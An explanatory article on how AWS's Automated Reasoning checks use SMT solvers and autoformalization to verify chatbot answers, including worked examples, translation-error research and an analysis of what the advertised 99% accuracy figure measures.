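# Neha Rungta and AWS on what formal verification can guarantee about AI answers

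## What Rungta and AWS say logic can prove about an AI answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Much of its output is correct, but this method doesn't guarantee it, and sometimes the model produces a plausible statement that is false or unsupported, which researchers call a hallucination. Byron Cook, a scientist at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, argued in Fortune (2025) that hallucination is inherent in how these models work, since the same process lets them find links between distant ideas. It becomes a problem when the truth matters, such as when someone asks about health-care policy or an AI agent is about to send somebody's money.

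AWS sells a partial remedy based on automated reasoning, a much older branch of computer science that uses software to prove or refute statements in mathematical logic. Using it to prove that a system meets a stated requirement is called formal verification. The main tool is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver. This program takes a list of statements, some logical ("if the visitor is a senior, a discount applies") and some arithmetical ("the fee is 75% of $50"), and decides whether they can all be true together. If they can, it produces an example with a value for every variable. To prove that a conclusion follows from some assumptions, an engineer has the solver search for a case in which the assumptions hold and the conclusion fails. If no such case exists, the conclusion follows.

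Neha Rungta has spent her career on such tools. She holds a doctorate in computer science from Brigham Young University and worked at NASA's Ames Research Center before she moved to AWS. AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024) dates the move to 2016, while SiliconANGLE's *Automated reasoning versus machine learning* (2020) dates it to 2017. At AWS she worked on IAM Access Analyzer and S3 Block Public Access, two products that control who can reach a customer's data. She was Director of Applied Science at AWS Identity when Geronimo (2025) interviewed her for *Why enterprise security must anticipate, not chase* in December 2025.

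### Rungta's own account

Rungta gave her fullest public explanation in December 2024 at AWS's annual re:Invent conference, the week the company announced that it would apply automated reasoning to generative AI. She described automated reasoning to AIwire as "the use of mathematical logic to prove correctness of systems" and said it began in areas such as aerospace, where mistakes are very expensive. Unlike language models, the models it uses consist of rules, "a set of declarative statements about what's true of the system", together with the assumptions behind them and the outputs that must hold for given inputs. Some techniques prove formal theorems, some turn the problem into a question of satisfiability, and some analyse program code.

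Rungta's example of the benefit was Block Public Access, a setting in Amazon's storage service, S3. Companies have leaked a lot of data by accidentally leaving their S3 "buckets", the containers that hold their files, open to the internet. Rungta said a customer who turns the setting on has an assurance that the bucket does not grant the public unrestricted access, "not today or any time in the future", even as AWS launches new features around it.

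This promise relies on a program named Zelkova, which Rungta (2022) described to a conference of verification researchers in *A billion SMT queries a day*. Zelkova takes an access policy and a question about it, translates both into a query for SMT solvers, runs several solvers in parallel and returns the first answer. For Block Public Access, AWS uses Zelkova to check whether a bucket policy grants public access whenever a customer tries to attach or change one. The guarantee lasts because AWS repeats this check, since an earlier proof could not cover a policy written later. If the solvers run out of time, the system classifies the bucket as public and therefore restricts access to it.

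In Rungta's terms, this gives the customer a universal statement. Testing can show that a hundred attempts to read a bucket failed, while a proof covers every attempt that the policy language can describe, including those nobody thought of. But she said in the same talk that "the correctness of the answer depends on asking the right question." With Block Public Access, the customer does not have to choose the question, because AWS has chosen it in advance.

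In the 2024 interview, Rungta added two more conditions that matter a great deal for generative AI. AIwire had asked, in effect, why everyone does not already use the technique. She answered that developing and testing the rules takes more effort than running the software, and requires people who know both the logic and the subject. "How do you know that your rules are right for a complex system?" she asked. People have to validate the rules and know how they interact with an environment. "You don't have the rules of the entire world," she said. Five years earlier, she had told SiliconANGLE much the same thing, that automated reasoning is for "the things where we know there exists a definitive set of rules".

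She was still optimistic. She thought generative AI would be transformative, and that automated reasoning would become easier and cheaper to apply to language models as they became smaller and better tuned to particular domains.

Since then, she has spoken about generative AI mostly in terms of what agents may do. MENA TECH's *From reactive to proactive* records a roundtable at re:Invent 2025 where she discussed Cedar, a language for specifying who or what may perform which action. She called for "soft but deterministic boundaries" on agents and said that automated reasoning "really shines" there, because one can state such rules precisely and verify them across a system. Her example for Geronimo was an agent that pays insurance claims by itself up to a certain sum and leaves larger ones for a person to review, with the company moving the threshold as it learns. She also conceded that nothing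 physically stops anyone from building a system without such controls.

In her re:Invent talk that month, according to the machine-generated transcript Kazuya published in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, she repeated the promise about S3 buckets and then described an AI agent that reviews software designs and code against a company's security requirements. One such requirement at AWS is to use an internal software library that its makers have mathematically proved correct. She pointed out that the proof doesn't help a team that has never heard of the library. These are sensible points about security engineering, but the claim that logic can certify a chatbot's sentence comes from AWS's product pages and its researchers.

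### Automated Reasoning checks and the four verdicts

Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) is part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards that companies can place around AI applications. AWS opened a preview of ARc on 3 December 2024, promising "a verifiable proof" that a language model's response is accurate in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024). General release followed on 6 August 2025, when *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) added a figure of "up to 99% accuracy", which is a claim about measured performance rather than a logical proof.

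A company first uploads a document containing its rules, for instance on parental leave or airline refunds. Language models translate the document into a policy model, which lists variables, each described in English, and the logical rules that relate them. People who know the policy can then review, test and correct the result. When a chatbot answers a customer's question, language models translate the exchange into premises (the facts assumed in the answer) and a conclusion (what is supposed to follow from them). The solver then compares these with the policy model.

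A rule in a policy model looks like this one, from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

The operator comes first, and `=>` stands for "if … then", so the line means that full-time staff with over 12 months' service qualify for parental leave. This one rule is enough to produce all four logical verdicts. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the AWS research paper on the service by An, Bayless and colleagues, defines them exactly. Rungta is not a co-author. Here M stands for the policy model, P for the premises and C for the conclusion. The sign ⊨ means "entails", so whatever is on its right is true in every case where everything on its left is true.

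- Valid: M ∧ P ⊨ C. The rules and the premises together force the conclusion. "You are full-time and have been here 14 months, so you are eligible."
- Invalid: M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C. The rules and the premises force the opposite of the conclusion. "You are full-time and have been here 14 months, so you are not eligible."
- Satisfiable: M and P entail neither C nor ¬C. The conclusion is consistent with the rules and premises but does not follow. "You are full-time, so you are eligible." It depends on the months.
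- Impossible: M ⊨ ¬P. The premises contradict the rules before the conclusion even comes into play. "Given that you are full-time, have been here 14 months and are ineligible for leave, …"

ARc tests for Impossible first because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. If the premises contradict the rules, M and P entail both C and ¬C, so without the earlier test any answer would meet the conditions for both Valid and Invalid. A conflict among the policy model's own rules can also produce the Impossible result, according to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding*. For example, if a vetter adds the bare statement that everyone is eligible for parental leave, any question whose premises describe an ineligible employee will contradict the model.

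The method reads the same rule literally. If a full-time employee with six months' service is told "you are not eligible", the verdict is Satisfiable, because the rule gives one way to qualify and does not exclude others. Most readers of the rule would accept that answer as correct. If the company means that *only* employees who meet the rule's conditions qualify, somebody has to put that into the policy model.

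The process can also end without a logical verdict for three reasons: the text is too complex, its translations disagree, or the policy model has no vocabulary for it.

A Valid verdict therefore comes with logical soundness, the property of a proof method that never derives a false conclusion from true premises. (The paper also uses "soundness" for a measured score, one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals.) The verdict can also be inspected, in a way that few other methods of checking a chatbot can match. For Valid, Invalid and Impossible findings, the service returns the relevant rules, which An and colleagues say are enough for someone to repeat the proof with a separate theorem prover.

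AWS's plain-language explanations are looser than the paper's definitions. In AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), valid means that "the answer is correct", which is a broader claim than that a policy model entails the answer. The 2024 announcement, AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks*, described Valid results that come with a list of unstated assumptions "necessary for the result to hold", for example that an airline ticket is of a type that allows changes. Under the paper's definition, an answer that needs extra assumptions is Satisfiable. The preview may have worked differently, or the announcement may have used the word more loosely. In either case, the paper's conditions are the better guide for reading the product pages.

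### A worked example: the park

An and colleagues illustrate all this with an invented policy on park admission. Regular admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a flat $10 processing fee. Visitors may pay up to half of their final admission with credits worth $1 each, which they buy in batches of five at $0.60 per credit. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% federal tax applies to the final expense.

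A user writes that they are a senior, that they want to come in the low season and that they have $35.40. Can they visit? The chatbot answers that $35.40 is not enough. The premises are the age class, the season and the sum; the conclusion is that the visitor cannot enter. The obvious calculation supports the chatbot. A less obvious one does not:

| Step | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee (75% of $50) | $37.50 | $37.50 |
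| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Paid by credit | none | $15, bought for $9 |
| Paid in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Expense with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits, the visitor is 35 cents short. Buying 15 credits gets the visitor in with six cents to spare, although the discount is smaller. No other purchase works, because five or ten credits leave the total above $37 and twenty would cover more than half of the fee.

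So the rules and premises hold in one case where the visitor stays out and in another where the visitor enters. The verdict is therefore Satisfiable rather than Valid, and the service returns both cases as feedback. The key difference between them is the number of credits. The researchers also tested two Anthropic models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 in its reasoning mode. Both classified the chatbot's answer as valid and produced plausible but flawed arguments for it. Newer models may well do better on this puzzle. The solver has an advantage because its search covers every value that the rules allow, so finding the case where the visitor enters doesn't depend on thinking of buying credits.

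In the example, the chatbot's "no" is wrong in ordinary English, because the visitor can get in by buying credits. The check still labels it Satisfiable rather than Invalid, because the policy model treats the visitor's number of credits as unknown. "Yes, $35.40 is enough" would be Satisfiable for the same reason. The check rightly doesn't approve the "no", but it also wouldn't approve a "yes" that didn't mention the credits.

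The other point concerns the phrase "final expense". An and colleagues apply the tax to what the visitor actually spends, $32.125, but a park could just as well mean a tax on the full admission fee of $38.125. The tax would then be $3.8125, and the cheapest route with credits would cost $35.9375. No route would fit the budget, so "No, $35.40 is not enough" would be Valid. The solver would be equally sound on both readings, but it cannot determine which one the park intended.

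### What a Valid verdict leaves open

First, the proof doesn't establish whether the policy is true or current, because it takes M as given. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a workflow in which a company saves an immutable version of its tested policy and attaches that version to its application. If an airline tightens its refund rules and nobody updates the policy model, the service will still prove, correctly, that a passenger is due a refund under the old rules. As Cook told IT Brew (2026), "It's still humans making decisions about what should be true and not true".

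The solver also can't check whether the user's facts are true. When the park visitor claims to be a senior, the proof takes that claim as a premise. If the visitor is actually 40, the proof is still valid even though the visitor owes the full price. AWS's documentation gives a similar warning about malicious input, because the service validates exactly what it receives.

Another limit is completeness, which Rungta's remark about "the rules of the entire world" points to. AWS states that a Valid result covers only the parts of a text that the policy's variables capture. In its example, a student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy model has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the answer might come out Valid because the word "fake" is lost before the solver checks it.

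Missing exceptions are just as awkward, because in this kind of logic adding a rule never cancels a conclusion that already follows. Suppose the leave policy excludes contractors and the policy model omits this. If a full-time contractor with 14 months' service is told "you are eligible", that answer is judged Valid. If a vetter then adds the exclusion as a separate rule without changing the original, the two rules contradict each other for that contractor and the verdict becomes Impossible. The vetter has to rewrite the original rule. Rungta was referring to this kind of labour when she spoke of the "tons of work" in knowing that one's rules are right.

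According to an HKU SPACE article on the service (2025), the method does not apply to predictions about the future, ambiguous situations or subjective decisions that call for human judgement.

Little of this applies to Rungta's S3 example. A bucket policy is already in a formal language, with a fixed meaning for each statement, and S3 enforces that same text. AWS supplies the question, and no customer has to assert anything about their age or their doctor. AWS also runs the rules that determine who can open a bucket, so for this narrow purpose it has nearly all of them. S3 then acts on the result by locking down a bucket that the check classifies as public. Automated Reasoning checks, by contrast, work in what AWS calls detect mode. They return findings, and the company's own software has to determine whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information. An HR handbook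 and a chatbot's reply are also both in English, so a language model has to translate them into logic before the solver can prove anything about them, and the translation can be wrong.

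## How errors enter when language is translated into logic

Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) depends on autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal logic. It translates the company's document in advance, then translates every answer the chatbot gives. The solver's guarantee covers neither translation. If a model writes `tenureMonths = 14` for somebody who joined four months ago, the solver will prove that this person qualifies for parental leave, and the proof will be valid even though the tenure is wrong. Clark and Katz (2026) write in *FOL-Proof* that adding a solver "moves the problem to the auto-formalization stage".

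### From the document to the policy model

An and colleagues describe how ARc builds a policy model. The service first cuts the document into short passages, because language models reason less well over long texts full of distracting material. A language model then picks out the statements in each passage that logic can express and writes variables and rules for them. Its prompt includes what it has already declared for that passage, so that it doesn't create the same variable twice. If the result contains an error such as malformed syntax, the service sends the faulty lines back with the reason they failed, and the model tries again.

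Next, the service joins the pieces. One passage of a staff handbook might have produced a variable called `isFullTime` and another `worksFullTime`. The service converts the text of each variable into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups the variables whose numbers are close together, and merges each group into a single variable. If two variables share a name but belong to different groups, it renames them. It then rewrites the rules to use the merged variables and deletes exact duplicates.

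The service can merge too few variables or too many. If `isFullTime` and `worksFullTime` remain separate, a rule about one doesn't apply to an employee whom the chatbot describes with the other. If the service merges a ticket's booking date with its travel date, it treats rules about two different dates as rules about the same date. A model can also skip an important sentence.

Syntax repair doesn't prevent these errors, because a well-formed rule can still misstate the policy. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of translating mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, Lean accepted 87.2% of an AI agent's translations as well-formed, but only 57.7% kept the original meaning. Lean's error messages improved both figures, but nearly half of the extra translations that compiled because of them were unfaithful. Across eight systems, the gap between the acceptance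 rate and the faithfulness rate ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. There are signs that newer models make fewer of these mistakes. When GPT-5.2 graded two models released after it, a review classified only 4 of its 54 rejections as real translation errors.

### Vetting the rules

When An and colleagues ran the service on a 274-page document, it produced a policy model with 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. Vetting a policy model is optional, but ARc gives the people who do it three kinds of help with its size.

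An automatic consistency check looks for variables that no rule uses, rules that contradict each other, and groups of rules unconnected to the rest. Vetters can also read the rules in the solver's notation or in structured "if … then …" English. The service produces this English from fixed templates rather than with a language model, so the explanation can't introduce a hallucination. But if a vetter describes a mistake in ordinary language and asks for a correction, a language model writes the new rule, so someone ought to read the new rule too.

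A vetter can also test the policy model by writing a question and an answer, stating the verdict they should get, and running the whole check on them. If the verdict is different, the fault may be in the policy model or in the translation of the test. ARc can also have the solver search the policy model for situations that the rules allow. The solver works out the verdicts for these in logic, without translating any English, so if a vetter disagrees with a result, the fault must be in the policy model.

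Byron Cook of AWS, who co-wrote the paper, explained the idea in *The Great Security Update*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded the week after re:Invent 2025. The service finds interesting corner cases in the logic and shows customers what answer they would get in each. Customers who dislike an answer can say why in plain language, and the language model tries again. Cook compared this to how logicians have long worked with experts in aerospace or railway switching. They go through examples until they find no more problems, and then, in his words, "you say, well, I hope that's what we're trying to prove".

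That hope is reasonable, but generated tests can't reveal what the policy model omits, because the solver can only vary what the model contains. If a leave policy excludes contractors but the model has no variable for contractor status, no generated test will mention contractors. A vetter has to notice the omission by rereading the document or thinking to write a test about contractors.

Sometimes the translation is fine but the policy itself is unclear. Cook's example was the requirement that "all data at rest is encrypted", which leaves open what counts as encryption and whether data that constantly circulates through a network is ever at rest. Cook called getting the specification right by far the hardest part of the work. Rungta has a similar worry about knowing that one's rules are right. On Software Engineering Daily in April 2026, Cook added that complaints from a company's customers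 can reveal mistakes in its rules, and that such mistakes are "actually fairly common" when companies bring their policies into a system like this.

### From an answer to premises and a conclusion

The chatbot's customer is waiting, so no person checks the translation of each answer. Instead, ARc has several language models, three in the standard configuration, translate the same exchange separately. Given "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", a model should produce the premise that the visitor's funds are at least 50 and the conclusion `isEntryAllowed`. The solver then compares the meanings of the translations, so "not less than 50" matches "at least 50".

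The confidence score for each pair of premises P and conclusion C is the share of translations that entail "if P, then C" without also ruling out P. A translation that contradicted P would otherwise support any conclusion, which is also why ARc tests for Impossible first. If the translations from two models imply that the park visitor cannot enter and the translation from a third implies that the visitor can, the service has two competing claims, with scores of 2/3 and 1/3.

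By default a claim needs 3/3. If it falls short, the finding is TranslationAmbiguous, and the solver doesn't judge the answer. The service returns two of the conflicting translations and a concrete case that fits one but not the other. An application can use these to ask a clarifying question. In Cook's example, one translation has the customer flying first class and the other has them in coach, so the chatbot can ask which is right or look it up in a database.

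The other finding specific to translation is NoTranslations, which means the models could not express some or all of the text with the policy model's variables. A question about the weather should produce this finding when checked against a parental-leave policy. So will a relevant question if the policy model lacks the variable for it. A long answer can produce NoTranslations for one sentence and a logical verdict for the next. An and colleagues found that rewriting the answer is often the wrong remedy for either finding, because the problem is in the policy model. It may lack a variable, or it may have two that overlap in meaning, so that different models choose different ones.

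Agreement among three models is good evidence that they have translated the text correctly. If each mistranslated one answer in ten, independently of the others, all three would be wrong together only once in a thousand answers. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a sentence that is hard to translate is hard for every model, and comparing the translations cannot reveal an error they all share. Suppose an employee who has worked at a company for 11 months writes, "I'll have been here 14 months when the baby arrives." All three models might translate this as `tenureMonths = 14`. If the company counts service on the day of the application, the employee does not yet qualify, and a Valid verdict would be wrong despite a confidence score of 3/3.

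Cook said that when the theorem prover finds that the translations agree, AWS's assurance is "relatively high". He added, "That's why we're 99%, not 100%."

An AWS experiment provides some evidence on how far to trust agreement between translations. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026), Hou, Erata and colleagues had a small language model translate each test problem ten times, then grouped the translations that were logically equivalent. Three of the four authors work at AWS and also co-wrote the ARc paper. With their best training method, a translation picked at random was correct 24.1% of the time, and one from the largest group was correct 25.9% of the time. At least one of the ten was correct for 31.5% of the problems, so the most common translation was sometimes wrong even when the model had also produced a correct one. ARc has a stricter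 rule, requiring unanimity among several models that are presumably much better translators, but the experiment still gives reason not to assume that the most common translation is correct.

### An airline's refund policy

An and colleagues tried the whole process on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. Near the beginning, the document states that passengers are not entitled to a refund if their flight operated and they didn't travel. A later section lists special circumstances in which they may get one after all, such as when the airline denied them boarding. The language model turned these into two rules:

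`(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel)) (not isRefundEligible))`

`(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING) isRefundEligible)`

A passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated then asks whether they can get a refund, and the chatbot correctly says yes. The premises are that the flight operated and that the passenger did not travel because they were denied boarding. One rule implies that the passenger is eligible for a refund, and the other implies the opposite. No case can satisfy the premises and both rules, so the verdict is Impossible.

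People reading the policy aren't confused, because they assume that a specific exception overrides a general rule. ARc's logic has no such convention, so the vetter has to rewrite the general rule, as with the contractors and parental leave. The conflict is also easy to miss beforehand. Checking that all the rules can hold at once won't reveal it, because the two rules can both be true as long as nobody is denied boarding on a flight that operates.

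This was one of the better ways for the translation to fail, because the Impossible verdict identified the two rules responsible. If the model had overlooked the exception altogether, the chatbot's correct "yes" would have been marked Invalid. Worse, an incorrect "no" would have been marked Valid, with a proof supporting it.

The policy was also ambiguous in ways that no translator could have resolved. It covers a death before the day of travel, but it is unclear whether it covers a death on the day itself. It offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether passengers who waited and flew anyway qualify. In an earlier version of the paper, Bayless and colleagues argue that only people with authority over a policy can settle what it was supposed to mean.

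To measure the effect of vetting, the researchers assembled 62 test items. Some were sentences copied from the policy, some were questions and answers written by a language model, and others were written by three people. The researchers judged by hand that 44 items deserved the verdict Valid and 18 deserved a different one. With the unvetted policy model, ARc approved 11 of the 44 valid items and wrongly approved 2 of the other 18. After vetting, it approved 20 of the 44 and none of the 18. Revising the policy model took several person-hours.

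This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A check that wrongly approved one bad answer in ten would still make no mistakes on 18 bad answers about 15% of the time. The vetters left only about a third of the tests unused while correcting the rules, and the published counts combine these with the rest, so performance on new questions could be worse. Even after those hours of work, the check withheld approval from 24 of the 44 correct items.

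The researchers also acknowledge that tables of numbers, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to formalize without human vetting. Ordinary sentences are hard to translate when they contain ambiguous pronouns, implied time limits or conditions, or nested clauses and negations, all of which are common in insurance policies.

### Looking for wrong translations

One proposed way to catch these errors without a person reading every rule is to translate the logic back into English and check for changes. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested a version of this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A model translated each rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, and a solver checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. At first, they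 were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. After a model diagnosed which step had failed and repaired only that step, the range rose to between 79% and 95%.

A match still doesn't prove that the translation is right. If the model drops a condition in the first translation, the English made from its logic will lack it too, and the final version will match the faulty one. To see how often the meaning had changed, Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model that judges whether one text implies another. Across all their methods, it flagged a change in 16% of the rules that had matched and 29% of those that had not. They warn that this model is unreliable on legal language, so 16% is not an error rate. But the comparison suggests that a match is informative but far from conclusive. Exceptions were again among the hardest cases. The back-translation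 sometimes restated an exception as a positive rule, and the next translation then gave it the opposite meaning.

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) is closer to Rungta's own field because it covers rules about who may access what. A back-translation check found 26 of 31 errors, or 24 when the researchers used a judge from a different family of models. The errors it missed dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. This is worrying because a hurried human reader could easily miss them too. The experiments relied mostly on errors the researchers inserted on purpose, so the detection rate may differ in ordinary use.

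A simpler check is to show a language model the text and the logic and ask whether they agree. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), the researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 as this kind of judge and then reviewed 50 cases by hand. In six of them, the model missed a subtle error, such as one property swapped for another. It also wrongly flagged formulas that were logically equivalent to the original.

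Clark and Katz, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, use a program that reaches its final verdict without a language model. It derives the possible logical readings of a sentence from a grammar of English that linguists built by hand. "Every student read a book" can mean that all the students read the same book, or that each read some book, not necessarily the same one. A solver then checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to one of these readings. If the program cannot complete its search, it abstains.

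Clark and Katz tested their program on 2,000 long sentences, each paired with a formula. Half of the formulas contained one deliberate error. The program classified every pair correctly. The best language model they tried as a judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but caught only 49.9% of the faulty ones. That judge was a small open model, and a current frontier model would probably do better. Clark and Katz also used their program to filter three sets of reasoning problems, answering a problem only if the program had certified every sentence in it. All of the answers were correct, but the system answered only 26%, 57% and 70% of the problems in the three sets.

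This would be harder to do for a refund policy, because the test sentences follow regular patterns and the researchers had to prepare a separate set of interpretation rules for each kind of problem, with help from a language model. The grammar also allows some readings that hardly any speaker would mean. For example, the program certified some formulas that translate "Some A is not P" as "No A is P".

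## What the 99% figure measures

Users of Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) need to know how often errors like these lead ARc to approve a wrong answer. AWS advertises a figure of 99%, but its description of that figure doesn't match what its researchers measured.

### The advertised figure

AWS launched the service in August 2025 and promised "up to 99% verification accuracy" in a blog post. In a shorter notice dated 6 August, it promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". AWS repeated the second wording in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (21 November 2025) and, with one preposition changed, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (16 June 2026).

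Byron Cook told Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, that the service "can verify accuracy by up to 99%", in an interview Vogels published as *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026). Neha Rungta gave her fullest explanation of automated reasoning eight months before AWS first advertised the figure.

"Verification accuracy" sounds like the share of all verdicts that are right, which was about 42% in AWS's main published experiment. "Accuracy at detecting correct responses" sounds like the share of correct answers that the check approves (its recall), which was about 15% in the same experiment. The figure above 99% was the soundness score, which is one minus the share of all checked answers that ARc wrongly approved.

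AWS didn't name a test, dataset or method for the figure at launch. The first version of the research paper by An and colleagues came three months later, on 12 November 2025, and the notice of 21 November didn't mention it. The soundness score is the most likely source of the advertised number, because the researchers aimed for at least 99% on it. But AWS may have had an internal test that it never published.

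The June 2026 notice also promises "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing", but a figure of 99% can only come from testing. A week later, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) left the number out and said that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

### The experiment

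An and colleagues presented the current version of their paper on 28 July 2026 at CAV, a leading conference on formal verification, according to CAV's *Program*. CAV's *Accepted Papers* lists it as one of six industrial experience reports and case studies.

The researchers started with ConditionalQA, a public collection of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They used 391 question-answer pairs about 59 documents and altered correct answers to make faulty ones. Deleting a necessary condition should change the verdict to Satisfiable, and switching "yes" to "no" while keeping the conditions should change it to Invalid. They also merged contradictory answers to produce a few Impossible ones, and kept 14 questions that the documents don't answer. The resulting dataset, ConditionalQA-logic, has 377 pairs that should be judged Valid and 186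 that shouldn't.

That makes 563 pairs. The researchers checked each one three times, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input, for a total of 1,689 decisions. ARc generated the policy models itself and nobody vetted them. At the strictest setting, where all three translations have to agree, An and colleagues report these counts:

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
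| Correct answers (1,131) | 169 | 962 |
| Wrong or incomplete answers (558) | 10 | 548 |

All the published measures follow from these four numbers:

- Soundness score: 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.
- False-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that ARc approves: 10/558 = 1.8%.
- Precision, the share of approvals that are right: 169/179 = 94.4%.
- Recall: 169/1,131 = 14.9%.
- Ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right: (169 + 548)/1,689, published as 42.4%.

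In the November 2025 version, on a slightly smaller dataset, An and colleagues reported a soundness score of 99.2% and a recall of 15.6%.

ARc rarely approved a wrong answer, but it approved only about one answer in nine, even though two-thirds were correct. Approving every answer would have given an ordinary accuracy of 67%, well above ARc's.

In counting 548 correct refusals, the researchers treated every result other than Valid as a refusal. If an answer contradicted the policy and ARc returned TranslationAmbiguous, this counted as a success, although ARc had not found the contradiction. The figure therefore doesn't show how often ARc can tell a user what is wrong with an answer.

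### How other methods did

An and colleagues ran other checking methods on the same pairs. In the simplest, a language model reads the document and judges the answer. They tried this with one call to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without extended reasoning, and with a panel of three calls that all had to agree. SelfCheckGPT samples several responses from a model and looks for inconsistencies. LINC, like ARc, translates text into logic for a theorem prover, but it gets several translations from one model, runs the prover on each, and takes the majority result.

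| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| AI judges, three calls agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| AI judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
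| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

LINC has the best soundness and precision, but it failed to formalize the text in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, compared with 5 for ARc. It therefore seems unlikely that anyone would use it for this purpose. In the November version, which had no results for LINC, the researchers called 99% soundness "unattainable by existing approaches". They dropped this claim from the later version.

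ARc and the AI judges are closer than they appear from the soundness scores. The three-call panel made 20 more wrong approvals than ARc, but also 197 more correct ones. About 5.6% of ARc's approvals were wrong, compared with 7.6% of the panel's. With so few errors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

In another experiment in the paper, the researchers used the dataset from the November version and gave the panel of judges ARc's automatically generated rules instead of the original document. The panel's soundness score rose from 98.3% to 98.9%, while its recall fell from 29.0% to 24.7%. With the rules, the panel made 18 wrong approvals and 259 correct ones, compared with 13 and 163 for ARc, which uses the solver, on the same data. Some of ARc's caution may therefore come from having the policy written out as explicit rules rather than from the solver. However, the judges can't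 supply a proof that someone else can check.

The table also shows that requiring three translations of each answer to agree raised the soundness score from 98.4% to 99.4% and cut recall from 28.0% to 14.9%. This removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct ones, or nearly nine correct approvals for each wrong one. Requiring only two of the three to agree gave a soundness score of 99.2% and a recall of 16.9%.

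It is less clear that agreement makes an approval more trustworthy. Precision rose from 92.2% to 94.4% in the later version, but in the November version it fell from 93.8% to 92.6%, even though the soundness score went up. Both changes are small enough to be noise, but the lack of a clear gain is consistent with the concern that the models make the same mistakes. The extra translations also slow the check, which takes 5 to 15 seconds per answer on average.

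### Whether the soundness score is the right measure

By calculation from the published counts, a checker that refuses everything scores 100%. One that approves everything scores 67% on this dataset, but would score 99% with a chatbot that is wrong only 1% of the time. On these 1,689 decisions, a checker could make 16 wrong approvals and no correct ones and still meet the 99% target.

The panel of AI judges could also reach 99% soundness by discarding half of its approvals at random. On average, this would leave 15 wrong approvals and 183 correct ones, for a soundness score of 99.1% and a recall of 16.2%. AWS says it compares systems by requiring a high soundness score and then preferring the higher recall, which would rank this modified panel above ARc.

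An and colleagues acknowledge that their score "rewards abstention and is incomplete on its own", so they report recall alongside it. Precision measures how likely an approved answer is to be right, which is what somebody looking at that answer wants to know. The researchers say they prefer their own score because ARc's customers, companies whose chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval.

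The soundness score depends on the chatbot as well as on the check. The share of requests that end in a wrong approval is the share of answers that are wrong multiplied by the check's false-positive rate. In the experiment, this was 33% × 1.8%, or 0.6%. A company with a better chatbot will see a higher soundness score without any improvement in ARc.

The same dependence affects precision, and here it helps AWS's case. About 1 approval in 18 was wrong in the experiment, but a third of the answers were wrong to begin with, and one hopes that few companies would deploy a chatbot that bad. If ARc's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, the results for better chatbots would be:

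| Chatbot answers that are wrong | ARc's soundness score | Score for approving everything | ARc approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (the experiment) | 99.4% | 67% | 1 in 18 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 90% | 1 in 76 |
| 5% | 99.9% | 95% | about 1 in 160 |
| 1% | 99.98% | 99% | about 1 in 830 |

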